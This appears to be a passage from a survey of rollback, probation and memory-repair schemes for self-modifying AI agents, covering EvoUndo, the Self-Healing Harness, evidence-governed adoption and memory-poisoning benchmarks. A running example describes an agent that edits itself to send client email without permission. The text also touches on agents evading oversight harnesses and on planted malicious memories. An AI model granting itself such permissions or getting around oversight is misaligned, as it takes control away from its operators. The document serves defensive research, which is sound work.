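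## Accepting an edit only with a tested way back: EvoUndo and related schemes

An operator who first tries a rollback after an edit has gone wrong may find that it doesn't work. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) accepts a self-edit only if it comes with an undo that has already worked in a series of trials. Two related schemes instead test whether an edit does more good than harm, and drop the edit if the evidence is poor.

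### The four parts of a candidate

Suppose an agent's tools give up after waiting 30 seconds for an answer, and the agent changes the setting `timeout_sec` from 30 to 60. In EvoUndo it has to submit a candidate with four parts:

```
edit:      set timeout_sec to 60
record:    save the value of timeout_sec, and whether it exists
recovery:  if it existed, put the saved value back;
           if it didn't, delete it
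effects:   timeout_sec
```

The old value, 30, has to be recorded before the edit, because afterwards the settings contain only the new value, 60. Ding and colleagues argue more generally that an agent system can't add rollback later if it doesn't record the information rollback needs when it acts.

The record also covers settings that had no earlier value because the scaffold was using a built-in default. The correct way to undo an edit to such a setting is to delete it. Writing in the default value instead would leave behind a setting that overrides any later change to the default.

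Some information the recovery program needs doesn't exist until the edit runs. For example, a network connection gets its identifier only when the edit opens it, so the system passes the recovery program a receipt containing that identifier.

The list of effects specifies what the undo must restore, and the system checks that the list is complete. It compares the scaffold before and after the edit, adds any effects recorded while the edit ran, and rejects the candidate if any of these are missing from the list. When Sah and colleagues left an effect off the lists of 300 edits, the check caught all 300, and it raised no false alarms on 300 complete lists. An agent gains nothing by listing extra effects, because the undo then has more to restore. Anything not on the list must be exactly as it was before the edit.

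### Why one successful undo is not enough

A recovery program that sets `timeout_sec` to 30 would work in the state where the agent wrote it. It would fail if the operator had raised the value to 45 before the edit ran, or if the setting didn't exist. EvoUndo therefore tries each candidate in many hypothetical states of the scaffold. In each state, it saves the record, makes the edit, runs the recovery program and compares the result with the starting point.

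The candidate must first succeed in all ten development states, which also provide feedback if it fails. It then runs in 40 hidden states. Twenty of these vary ordinary details, such as a timeout of 0 or 300, or a tool that already exists under the same name. The other twenty differ in structure. For example, another program may already be using a network port.

On each set of twenty, the lower end of a 95% interval around the success rate, p, must be at least 0.85:

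```
lower end = p - 1.96 × √(p × (1 - p) / 20)

19 of 20:  0.95 - 0.096 = 0.854   passes
18 of 20:  0.90 - 0.131 = 0.769   fails
```

So a candidate may fail in one state per set, but not in two. The formula is crude for such small samples: for 20 successes out of 20 it gives a lower bound of exactly 1, although twenty trials can't prove that an undo never fails. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.839 for the same result, so no candidate could pass on twenty states alone. Sah and colleagues rescored their results with the Wilson interval on all 40 states together, and every decision stayed the same.

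The rule is still fairly strict. If the states are independent, an undo that works in 90% of them has about a 15% chance of passing both hidden sets, and about a 5% chance of passing both hidden sets and the development states.

### 197 useful edits without a working undo

The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, one try at each of 600 tasks that called for a change to a scaffold. The edit did its job in 478 cases and didn't in 122. Of the 478 useful edits, 281 had an undo that passed and 197 (41%) had one that failed.

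| What the edit changed | Useful, undo passed | Useful, undo failed | Not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Tools | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| Middleware | 1 | 75 | 24 |
| Event listeners | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Files and connections | 26 | 35 | 39 |
| Several of these at once | 29 | 31 | 40 |

The timeout example belongs to the easiest group, and middleware is the hardest. Middleware is a chain of small programs that each request passes through in a fixed order. One of these programs might limit how often the agent can call a service. An undo has to remove the new program and leave the others in their original order.

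The researchers then had the model try to repair the 197 failures. It could rewrite the record, the recovery program and the list of effects, but not the edit, so it couldn't make the undo easier by weakening the edit. It had four attempts per task, with feedback after each, and repaired none of the 197 with any of the four kinds of feedback. When it started again without feedback, it repaired six. But with the same four kinds of feedback, it had repaired between 101 and 117 of 120 candidates in which the researchers had planted errors.

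To find the reason, Sah and colleagues wrote a program that builds an undo mechanically, without a language model, from the edit and the full state of the scaffold. They ran it with two recovery languages, which are sets of commands that an undo may use. The basic language can restore settings, prompts, tools and the rules for choosing a model. The extended one can also restore the order of middleware, event listeners, files and connections, and can reverse several changes in the right order. The program found a working undo for 48 of the 197 with the basic language and for 191 with the extended one. The researchers attributed the remaining six failures to shortcuts in their program.

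For 143 of the failures, then, the basic language was too weak. The model could have understood the problem perfectly and still had no command that would solve it. For the other 48 the commands were sufficient, but the model lacked information. The feedback had named the kind of component that was wrong without identifying the item or how it differed from the original. The researchers next varied both things separately:

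| Feedback | Recovery language | Repaired, of the 48 | Repaired, of the 143 | Repaired, of all 197 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Basic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | Basic | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| General | Extended | 38 | 142 | 180 |
| Detailed | Extended | 34 | 133 | 167 |

The evidence supports both explanations, but they overlap. The extended language repaired 38 of the 48 with no better feedback, although those edits by definition didn't need it. Adding detailed feedback to the extended language made the results slightly worse, but not when the researchers tried another model, Qwen3.8-27B. With general feedback and the extended language, Qwen repaired only 18 of 48 tasks from the harder group, while gpt-oss-120b had repaired 47 of the same 48. The near-perfect figure in the table therefore depends a good deal on the model.

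### The later test on new tasks

In the main study, the feedback included summary scores from the hidden states, so the model had some information about those states in its later attempts. Sah and colleagues fixed this in a second test, which used 300 new tasks, the extended language and 100 hidden states that gave no feedback. They also varied the number of development states.

With two development states, 179 candidates passed, but 30 of them then failed the hidden test. With twenty states, 105 passed and none of them failed the hidden test, but the stricter requirement also rejected 47 good candidates. A candidate had to succeed in all twenty states, and an undo that works 96% of the time has a 56% chance of failing at least once in twenty tries. All 50 undos for event listeners were rejected, although 32 of them passed the hidden test.

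The results were also weaker overall. With ten development states, as in the main study, 42% of the new tasks ended with an accepted undo. In the main study, 77% of tasks ended with both a useful edit and an accepted undo after repairs. Event listeners fell furthest, from at least 99 of 100 tasks to none of 50 in the run with twenty development states, partly because that stricter test rejected the 32 good undos. Middleware fell from at least 72 of 100 to 6 of 50, but the strictness did not cause that drop, since only those six met the hidden standard. The two evaluations differ in several ways, so the new tasks may not account for the whole drop, but the later figures are the safer guide to what an operator could expect.

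### A plain copy did better

The least favorable result for EvoUndo is in an appendix, from a test that compared it with two kinds of saved copy. An agent made one edit and then a second, legitimate one, and the researchers tried to undo only the first.

| Method | Second edit in a different part | Second edit in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
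| Restore only the values the edit touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the full snapshot fails because it wipes out the second edit, as in the email example. Saving only the values that the edit touched avoids this. This method beat EvoUndo in both columns, succeeded on every task that EvoUndo did, and doesn't need a model to write anything. Wang and Qi also found that a stored copy restored an agent's behaviour, while a newly written undo did not.

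A tested recovery program therefore seems to add little to a good copy of instruction files, settings and other things that can be saved and written back. It could matter where no copy is possible, as with an open network connection. Sah and colleagues designed EvoUndo partly for such cases, but say they haven't shown it to be better there.

The researchers also note that EvoUndo checks only the parts of the scaffold they modelled. It doesn't cover outside services or programs that the scaffold doesn't manage, and an effect that can't be reversed still needs a compensating action. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of recovery in agents that use tools, includes a version of EvoUndo. In a scripted trial on two of the benchmark's workflows, that version first checked with the remote service whether a request had already gone through, and so avoided repeating it in all 40 simulated cases. This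 check prevents a second effect but doesn't undo the first.

*L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend themselves, labels such effects in advance. Each class of effect has a stated limit on how far it can be undone, and a tool is rated by the least reversible effect it can have. Read-only tools are in a tier called "jail", and tools with irreversible effects are in one called "wild". The label lets an operator see before a tool runs that its effects can't be undone, though it doesn't make them reversible.

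EvoUndo's tests have another gap that matters for agents with a memory. They run the undo straight after the edit or after one further edit, but a real agent would work for days before an undo. A candidate could therefore pass in all 50 states and still leave behind memories like those of Tallam's agent.

### The Self-Healing Harness: rules on probation

A reversible edit can still make the agent worse at something it used to do well. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues built a scaffold that looks for this damage (*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, 2026). The agent writes rules for itself, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action", and a separate program keeps or discards them. The agent can't edit that program, the evaluator that scores its work, or the saved test cases.

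After every turn, the evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 on task completion and coherence. A low score early in a long task may only mean that the agent hasn't finished, so the system watches how the scores move. It raises an alarm in two situations:

- The best score so far is below 0.5, and ten turns have gone by without an improvement of at least 0.02.
- The score falls more than 0.15 below the best in the session. After scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, for instance, a score of 0.4 sets off the alarm.

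The system then scores whether the agent called the right tools with the right inputs. If that score is low too, the system saves the session as a test case. In either case it posts a notice, which the agent can read before it writes a rule.

The alarm prompts the agent to add a rule but doesn't reverse anything itself. The rule takes effect at once, on probation. The system then tests the rule by replaying up to three saved failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where some of the scores were good. It keeps the rule if the score in question rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failures and no score drops by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. A drop of that size is enough to retire the rule, regardless of any gains elsewhere.

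Where replay is impossible, the system checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. If it has no earlier record, it treats the earlier failure rate as 100%, so a rule passes even when the failure returns in two of the three sessions. This test is easy to pass, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the system kept all 70 rules the agents proposed.

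### What the researchers measured

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, with and without the system, for 16 pairs of runs. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system kept 1,244 and retired 1,062.

Replays decided 383 of the retirements. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had fixed the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work. A system that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. The true number could be higher or lower. The researchers didn't repeat replays to check that the verdicts were stable, and a drop of 0.05 on one of several scores can easily happen by chance. But with only two protected cases, the replays must also have missed many side effects. Only 420 of the surviving rules passed a replay, so most were kept on the basis of the weaker test.

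The agents' average task score was higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but the difference was clearly more than chance in only two. In the larger of the two, on 166 tasks involving everyday apps, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Nobody knows how much of that gain comes from the probation, because the researchers didn't run agents that kept every rule they wrote. They call this the main comparison missing from the study.

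In one run, rules that had each passed their own test added up to a worse result. GPT-5.6 Luna, on the same app tasks, at first scored 0.017 above the ordinary agent. By the last quarter of the run, it had 70 active rules, up from 13, and scored 0.016 below the ordinary agent. As a further safeguard, the system replays saved cases with all the active rules together, but this didn't catch the decline. The replay covers only sessions saved after a failure and checks for a drop of 0.05 in a single case, whereas this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. Retiring rules one at a time wouldn't obviously help, because no single rule is known to be at fault. An operator with a version history of the whole rule set could restore the version from before the decline.

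The checks raised total spending by 72%. According to the paper's table, trials also took between two and almost nine times as long, mainly because the agent waits for the evaluator after every turn. The researchers assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the system, for example by storing a retired rule somewhere else.

### Evidence-Governed Adoption: a statistical test and a rehearsal

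An agent that proposes enough edits will eventually produce a bad one that passes a test by luck. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) works out how strict a test must be to prevent this. The paper presents a design with proofs and a simulation, but Lonkar hasn't tried it on a real agent.

Once the agent finishes an edit, nobody may change it, and an evaluator scores the old and new versions on tasks the agent hasn't seen. The edit must clearly improve at least one main measure without lowering any protected ability by more than a set amount. It must also pass fixed checks, such as limits on permissions, whatever its scores.

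"Clearly" means that the improvement survives three deductions:

```
lower bound = average measured gain
              - allowance for chance in that average
              - evaluator's estimated optimism
              - allowance for chance in that estimate
```

Optimism here means that the evaluator overrates the new version, perhaps because the edit makes the agent's answers sound more confident. To estimate it, a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, scores a separate sample. The allowances for chance follow from the sample sizes:

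```
e = 3 × 0.05 / (π² × j² × R)

allowance for the gain     = √(2 × ln(1/e) / n)
allowance for the optimism = √(8 × ln(1/e) / m)

j = 1 for the first edit tested, 2 for the second, and so on
R = number of measures
n, m = sizes of the two samples
```

Because e shrinks as j grows, each new proposal must pass a slightly stricter test. Together, the shares keep the chance of ever accepting an edit that breaks the requirements below 5%, however many edits the agent proposes.

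For the first edit, with two measures and 20,000 tasks in each sample, the allowances are 0.022 and 0.044. If the edit really makes the agent worse by 0.10 and the evaluator overstates the gain by 0.25, the measured gain is 0.15. A test that ignores the optimism gets a lower bound of 0.128, so it accepts the edit if the required gain is 0.05. The full test gets 0.15 - 0.022 - 0.25 - 0.044, or about -0.17, and rejects it.

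Lonkar simulated this situation 3,000 times, with ten proposed edits each time, about half of them harmful. The simpler test accepted at least one harmful edit in 2,997 runs, and the full test did so in none. With ten edits, the chance that at least one is harmful is 99.9%, or about 2,997 runs in 3,000, so the simpler test evidently accepted practically every harmful edit. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because an optimism of 0.25 and an actual loss of 0.10 made that result almost certain. When Lonkar set the optimism to 0.10 or to zero, neither test accepted any harmful edits.

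In another simulation, Lonkar left the evaluator's optimism at 0.25 but estimated it using a correction sample of tasks where it was only 0.05. The full test then accepted a harmful edit in all 3,000 runs. The guarantee holds only if the correction sample resembles the real test.

The test also requires a great many tasks. In Lonkar's example with three measures, an edit that beats the required gain by 0.10 needs about 85,000 evaluations per measure to be reasonably sure of passing, and the hundredth edit needs about 232,000. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, the test rejected between a quarter and a half of the good edits. A large company might manage this for a change to a product with millions of users, but it is impractical for a line that a personal agent adds to MEMORY.md.

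One idea in the paper is much easier to adopt. Lonkar compares the agent's protected abilities with those of a fixed earlier version, not the latest one. Suppose the permitted loss is 0.02 and each of ten edits lowers an ability's score by 0.01. If each edit is checked only against the version just before it, all ten pass and the agent ends up 0.10 worse. Checked against the fixed version, the third edit fails because the total loss has reached 0.03. This addresses the gradual drift that Tallam expects, as long as somebody keeps the fixed version and measures the ability that is declining.

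Before an edit that passes all of this becomes permanent, it goes through a canary, a trial in real use with limits on the share of requests, the tools and the data it can touch. The agent may not change itself during the trial, and a controller that the agent doesn't run can stop the trial. If the trial goes badly, the controller restores the old version.

Lonkar insists that this last step be a "tested recovery procedure" and not just an instruction to restore an old prompt. The operator should have the earlier configuration ready, with the matching tool versions and any steps needed to convert memory back to its old format. If the edit changes the memory store, the operator may also need a snapshot of it. The checklist for automatic adoption requires testing the rollback and any compensating actions before deployment. It doesn't set the number of trials or the criteria for success, both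 of which EvoUndo specifies. Lonkar also asks operators to identify irreversible actions beforehand and control them more strictly.

### Would any of them have stopped the email edit?

All three schemes keep some form of prior approval but apply it to different things. The earlier example of the agent that let itself send routine email without asking shows the difference.

EvoUndo would probably accept the edit. It changes one line of a prompt, a program can restore that line in any state, and the agent may well finish more tasks if it doesn't have to ask. Every edit has to wait for a program's approval, as with Exo's guardian, which only checks that the new version builds. EvoUndo's approval depends on whether the edit can be undone, and someone has to judge later, from the results, whether the edit was a good idea.

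In the Self-Healing Harness, the agent could start sending email under the new rule before the system had evaluated it, because a rule needs approval only to become permanent. The rule would stay if the replays showed better task scores, since the study's measures cover task reliability and not whether a client wanted the message. An operator could add a measure for unauthorised messages, but that would not undo the ones sent during probation.

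Lonkar's scheme could stop the edit before the agent emailed any clients, if the operator had written a fixed check that forbids email without permission. It is the closest of the three to traditional prior approval, and it lets operators require a person's consent for changes with serious consequences. Reversal is only the fallback for an edit that passes every test and then goes wrong in the limited trial. If the operator hadn't thought of email when writing the checks, the edit could pass here too, and the number of clients the agent emailed would depend on the limits of the trial.

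## Removing what a bad memory has produced, in one agent and in others

Suppose a shop's support agent has stored the entry "Customers can return home goods within 45 days", when the real limit is 30. By the time the manager notices, the agent has copied the figure into a summary of the shop's policies, written a refund skill that checks for 45 days, and quoted the wrong limit to a dozen customers. It has also sent the rule to a second agent, which runs the warehouse. Deleting the entry leaves the summary, the skill and the second agent's copy in place. Restoring the support agent's whole workspace from an earlier snapshot removes the summary and the skill, but it also removes everything true that the agent has learned since the snapshot.

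Deleting a bad entry can be enough when it is the only source of the fault. In *MemPoison* (2026), a test of planted memories, removing the one designated bad record from what the agent had retrieved cut the measured effect on its answers to below 3%. Shang and colleagues deleted harmful skills, but got most of the benefit only when they also deleted the skills derived from them.

### Tracing what depends on a false memory

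*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces dependency-guided rollback repair, a procedure for this harder case. It starts after the agent has given a wrong answer because of faulty memories and someone has identified those memories.

The procedure needs a detailed log. The agent records every step it takes, such as reading a memory, making a claim, calling a tool, answering or changing its memory. Each step lists the memories and earlier steps it used, and each memory lists its sources. In the shop, part of the log might look like this:

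```
M1  memory  "Home goods: 45 days"               source: S1
M2  memory  "Summary of shop policies"          sources: M1, M5
S7  claim   "The lamp qualifies for a refund"   used: M2
S8  answer  "You can return the lamp"           used: S7
```

If the manager reports M1 as false, the repair has five stages:

1. A program turns the log into a graph, with an arrow from each memory or step to whatever used it.
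2. It goes back to the step that wrote the faulty memory, if the log contains that step, and follows the arrows forward. Here it reaches M2, S7 and S8. It ignores steps that merely came later.
3. It clears any suspect item that also has support from an unaffected source.
4. It deletes the faulty memories and marks the unsupported steps as invalid. It can also quarantine a derived memory, which means keeping it for auditors but hiding it from the agent.
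5. It reruns the invalid steps that lead to the final answer, in their original order and with the repaired memory, and always produces a new final answer.

The third stage keeps the program from destroying sound work, but it is lenient, because one unaffected source is enough to keep an item, even if that source supports only part of it. For example, a travel plan with a destination and a budget is kept if an unaffected source supports only the destination. In the shop, the summary M2 also draws on M5, an entry about opening hours, so the summary would stay active with the 45-day figure still in it.

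Quarantine is also limited to unsupported memories that repeat a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, a date or an identifier. In the earlier example, the agent worked out the note "Don't call Maya before 11 a.m. Eastern" from the false entry that she lived in Denver. The note repeats no detail from that entry, so it would stay active unless the program happened to rerun the step that wrote it.

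These two rules probably explain a result from Wang and colleagues' main test. Of 143 derived memories that came under suspicion, 141 had trusted support, and the program quarantined none. The repair of the memory store consisted mainly of deleting entries that someone had already identified and rerunning the steps that wrote them.

The log relies on the model to list the evidence for its claims and answers, so if the model uses a memory without citing it, the graph has no arrow for that use. The graph also has no separate category for skills, so to trace the refund skill, the shop's software would have to record it as a memory, with its sources.

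### Three memories of one wrong button

One of the test cases involves three faulty memories. A user asks which new button appears at the top of a help article when someone opens it from the search results in ServiceNow, a workplace software product. The correct answer is "Attach to Private Task", but the agent answers "Add to Private Task". The error is in three places:

- a record of the page, with the wrong label
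- a statement drawn from that record, which says the wrong label appears near the article's heading
- a short note that gives the wrong label as the answer

The procedure deletes all three memories, invalidates two claims based on them, and looks up the page again. It then writes three new memories with the correct label and gives the right answer. Another method, which uses a language model to plan the repair, also deletes all three memories but produces the wrong label again. Clearing the whole memory fails too, because the agent loses the context it needs and answers "Edit".

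The example shows why rerunning the lookup matters, but it doesn't show that the procedure can find copies on its own, because all three memories were on the list of faults it received. A travel case is better evidence that it can. Another user's record had entered the agent's memory and changed the airline of a booked flight from ANA to Qantas, and a summary of the booking had picked up the error. With only the false record on its list, the procedure corrected the summary as well. The repair planned by a language model corrected the answer but not the summary, and the error came back.

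### How often the repair lasted

Wang and colleagues wrote 150 test cases about shopping, travel and customer support, and planted four types of fault: false values, outdated entries that should have been deleted or replaced, entries about another user, and summaries that had drifted from their sources. They kept a case only if the fault changed the final answer and affected at least one other item. All the methods in the main test used GPT-4o.

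A case counts as recovered if the new answer contains all the required facts and none of the false ones. The researchers then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent, repeated the user's last request, and counted a recurrence if the answer was wrong again. The last column of the table is the recovery rate multiplied by the share of recovered cases without a recurrence. It is approximate because the researchers excluded cases they couldn't judge automatically.

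| Method | Recovered | Recurred, of those recovered | Good memories kept | Model calls per case | Recovered and stayed so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Delete all memories retrieved by affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 | 19% |
| Audit the memory for suspicious entries | 32.0% | 29.2% | 98.0% | 10.4 | 23% |
| Repair the steps but not the memory | 60.7% | 34.1% | 99.7% | 4.7 | 40% |
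| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | 63% |
| Dependency-guided repair, rerunning every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 | 78% |

Dependency-guided repair corrected the most answers, but the repair planned by a model lasted in slightly more cases. Rerunning nearly everything produced the most lasting repairs, but needed about four times as many model calls as the selective version. The extra calls may well be worthwhile for a memory that an agent will use for months.

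The ranking of the methods also depends on the model. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the two leading methods were about equal: dependency-guided repair recovered 73.3% of cases and the model's plan 74.0%. With Qwen3.6-27B, dependency-guided repair recovered more cases, 66.0% against 61.3%, and fewer of them recurred. Each setup ran only once, so how much the scores would vary between runs is unknown. On 50 harder cases adapted from another benchmark, most of which had several faults, dependency-guided repair recovered 68.0% and the next best method 54.0%.

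The procedure's main weakness was outdated entries. It corrected the answer in 94.1% of these cases, but the fault recurred in 78.1% of the corrected ones. The recurrence test also counts a missing fact as a failure, so some of these agents may have lost the old entry without gaining its replacement.

None of the other methods restored a snapshot from before the fault. This gap matters because in the EvoUndo experiments a plain copy of the old values worked better than a recovery program written by a model.

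### Asking an agent to clean its own memory

Wang and colleagues told their program which memories were faulty, but in *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) left the agent to find them. In each of 310 cases, they confirmed that a malicious entry was in the agent's memory, gave the agent a neutral clean-up instruction that didn't mention the entry, and compared its memory before and after. They tested 24 setups, which combined OpenClaw or Hermes with four kinds of memory software and three models.

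On average, the agents removed or neutralised the bad entry in 86.3% of cases, but they kept every required good memory in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, so in about 30% of cases they dealt with the bad entry but lost required memories. The standard is strict, because losing even one required memory counts as a failure.

The share of cases that met both conditions varied widely between setups. Each range below covers the three models:

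| Memory software | With OpenClaw | With Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold's own files | 46–88% | 37–51% |
| Mem0 | 35–86% | 32–62% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 39–87% | 32–55% |
| A-MEM | 88–93% | 21–49% |

A-MEM has both the best and the worst result, so an operator can't tell whether memory software is safe without testing it in her own scaffold. GPT-5.5 scored between 86% and 93% in OpenClaw but between 24% and 62% in Hermes, so a strong model doesn't guarantee a good result either. These comparisons are imperfect because each percentage covers only the cases in which the malicious entry had entered that setup's memory, and because the results were judged by a language model, which agreed with two human reviewers about 91% of the time.

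The clean-up began from the memory as it stood just after the bad entry was added. The agent had not yet used the entry or built anything on it, so the refund rule would be harder to remove than most of these entries.

A version history is useful here even if nobody rolls anything back. If the shop's manager saves a snapshot before she asks the agent to clean up, she can compare it with the result and restore anything the agent deleted by mistake. Mistaken deletion was the most common failure in MemSecBench, and a snapshot makes it reversible as long as she checks.

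### Scoring a clean-up

Counting only deletions makes an empty memory look like a perfect repair. PurgeBench, a benchmark that Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, used to test a recovery tool, avoids this by combining three scores from 0 to 1:

```
recovery = 2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR) × RR

ER = share of bad entries removed
UR = share of the memory's usefulness kept
RR = resistance to the bad entries coming back
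```

The final score is RR multiplied by the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either is low. Suppose a clean-up removes 27 of 30 bad entries (ER = 0.9) but destroys half of the useful memory (UR = 0.5), and RR is 0.8. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or 0.64, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70, and the final score is 0.51. The score is zero if the clean-up does nothing, because ER is zero, or if it wipes the memory, because UR is zero.

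Munirathinam put 30 bad entries of five types into a memory store and compared seven ways of removing them. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source worked best, scoring 0.64. This method needs only a label for each entry's source, a much simpler form of provenance than Wang and colleagues' graph. A set of detectors that examine the text of each entry scored 0.036. They look for signs of prompt injection and leaked secrets, so it isn't surprising that they missed plausible false statements. A detector designed to check facts might do better.

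The source label helps only if the bad entry came from an untrusted source. If the shop's agent misread the manager's message, the 45-day rule would have a trusted label and survive. No automatic method could remove harmful instructions in otherwise legitimate entries from trusted sources without also destroying useful memory. The tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. Munirathinam designed the benchmark, the tool and the test, and acknowledges that nobody else has checked the results.

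### Records that stay in force after someone revokes them

Munirathinam's tool normally marks an entry as deleted instead of erasing it, so an operator can reverse a mistaken purge. This is version control for single entries, and it works only if the software skips marked entries when the agent searches its memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five memory systems skip them.

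The researchers gave each system a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, one reviewer is enough to release new software under the revoked policy, but not under the replacement. The researchers asked an ordinary question about a release, passed the search results to a model, and recorded whether the model approved the release. They ran ten trials for each combination of nine scenarios and nine models.

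Two setups returned the revoked policy with a mark that the application could have checked: Graphiti with its default settings, and mem0 after the researchers switched off the filter that normally hides expired entries. Both listed the revoked policy first in every scenario, ahead of the current one. The models received only the text, without the mark, and took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

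Filtering out the marked entries before the search reduced this to zero. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was out of date. Checking the model's chosen action reduced it to 18.1%, even though the check had the text of the revoked policies.

| Type of scenario | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| The prompt had no rule against the action | 81.0% |
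| The prompt had an explicit rule against it | 12.9% |

The two rows come from different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adding a rule. Most of the failures in the second row came from one scenario about deleting backups.

In these trials, the researchers had written the revocation mark themselves. When they instead gave the systems ordinary text saying a policy had changed, Mem0, langmem and cognee recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios and kept both policies. Graphiti recorded it in four. Zep recorded it in six but never shows applications the mark, so they can't filter by it. Unsafe actions were much rarer with Graphiti under these conditions, at 10%, but reached 45% with Zep.

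Shen and colleagues also built a guard that checks search results before the agent reads them. If two entries conflict and their dates are known, it withholds the older one. When there were no dates, an early version assumed that the first result was newer. On one system this hid the current policy and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both entries when dates are missing and reports the conflict.

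After a repair, an operator should ask the agent the original question again, through its normal search, because she can't tell from a mark in the database what the agent will read. ChronoMem avoids the problem for whole-store rollbacks because its searches can return only the active version.

### One message between two snapshots

The shop's warehouse agent still has the 45-day rule, because it has its own memory and repairing the support agent doesn't change that memory. Computer scientists studied a similar problem in groups of programs that save their states separately and send each other messages. Brian Randell described its worst form, the domino effect, in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975).

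Suppose the two agents save snapshots at different times and exchange one message between each snapshot and the next:

```
 9:00  warehouse agent saves a snapshot
 9:30  warehouse agent sends a message to support agent
10:00  support agent saves a snapshot
10:30  support agent sends a message to warehouse agent
11:00  warehouse agent saves a snapshot
11:30  warehouse agent sends a message to support agent
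12:00  support agent saves a snapshot
12:15  support agent stores the 45-day rule
12:30  support agent sends the rule to warehouse agent
13:00  the manager notices
```

The manager restores the support agent to 12:00, before it stored the rule. The support agent now has no record of sending the 12:30 message, but the warehouse agent still has a record of receiving it. To make their records consistent again, she has to restore the warehouse agent to its 11:00 snapshot, the last one before the message.

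This creates the same problem in the other direction. The support agent's 12:00 snapshot contains the warehouse agent's 11:30 message, which the warehouse agent had not yet sent at 11:00. The support agent therefore has to go back to 10:00, which undoes its 10:30 message and sends the warehouse agent back to 9:00. That undoes the 9:30 message, so the support agent has to return to the start of the day. Both agents lose the whole morning because of one false rule at 12:15, even though they had saved four snapshots between them.

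Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) review the standard remedies in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. Programs can coordinate their snapshots so that the saved states are always consistent with one another. A program can also save an extra snapshot when an incoming message would otherwise create a dependency of this kind. Finally, programs can log their messages, so that a restored program can process them again and return to the state it had reached.

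Coordinated snapshots would suit the shop because the manager runs both agents, but they are less practical when the agents belong to different companies. Replaying messages is a poor fit because it comes from crash recovery, where the aim is to restore lost work exactly. The manager wants a different result, because an exact replay of everything the warehouse agent received would give it the 45-day rule again.

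The domino effect also follows from a stricter standard than the shop needs. If the warehouse agent's 11:30 message said that 40 lamps were in stock, this was true whether or not the restored agent remembers sending it. The manager can keep the message and remove only the false rule and anything that depends on it. This would extend Wang and colleagues' graph across both agents. Each message would then need an identifier that appears in both logs, and the warehouse agent would have to record which of its memories came from the message. Wang and colleagues tested their procedure only within a single agent.

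### When a memory spreads

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a bad memory can spread beyond the agent that first stored it. It can reach other agents in messages or through a shared memory store, and it can pass from one user's memory into an organisation's. An agent can also include it in a tool request, which puts it in another system's records.

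A claim can become more convincing when an agent writes it down. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less, which suggests that this kind of repair can help. But if the support agent had already sent its version of the claim to the warehouse, correcting its notes wouldn't change the warehouse's copy.

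Agents that share one memory store are easier to repair in one respect, because there is only one copy to correct. But restoring an old snapshot also removes what every other agent has added since. Asking a second agent to confirm a fact gives little protection if both read from the same store because, as Shen and colleagues warn, a second query isn't an independent check. They also found that a revoked policy can still have influence through what an agent writes after reading it. Such a note may have no revocation mark, so a filter that looks for marks would miss it.

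Some shared state is stored outside every agent's memory. Suppose the support agent had also posted the 45-day rule on a message board that all the shop's agents can read. Restoring the support agent to an earlier snapshot would leave the board unchanged, and the agent could read its own post and store the rule again. So an operator has to save and restore the board separately, or block the agents' access to it.

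There is much less evidence about recovering from a bad memory that has spread than about how it spreads. *MemSecBench*, PurgeBench and Wang and colleagues' tests all measure repair of a single agent's memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which draws on 683 papers, finds little evidence on repairing what agents derive from bad state, or on whether repairs last once the agents start learning again. It points out that an attacker needs only one working path, while a repair has to cover every place the influence could return from.

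For now, the manager's most practical option is to send the warehouse agent a correction. This keeps the morning's work and doesn't require matching snapshots. But the agent will receive the correction as an ordinary message, and may store it next to the 45-day rule instead of replacing the rule. If its memory software behaves like the systems Shen and colleagues tested, a later search could return both, with the old rule first. She should check that the old rule no longer appears in the agent's search results, and look separately for any skills or summaries the agent has based on it.

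## Actions in the world that a restored checkpoint does not undo

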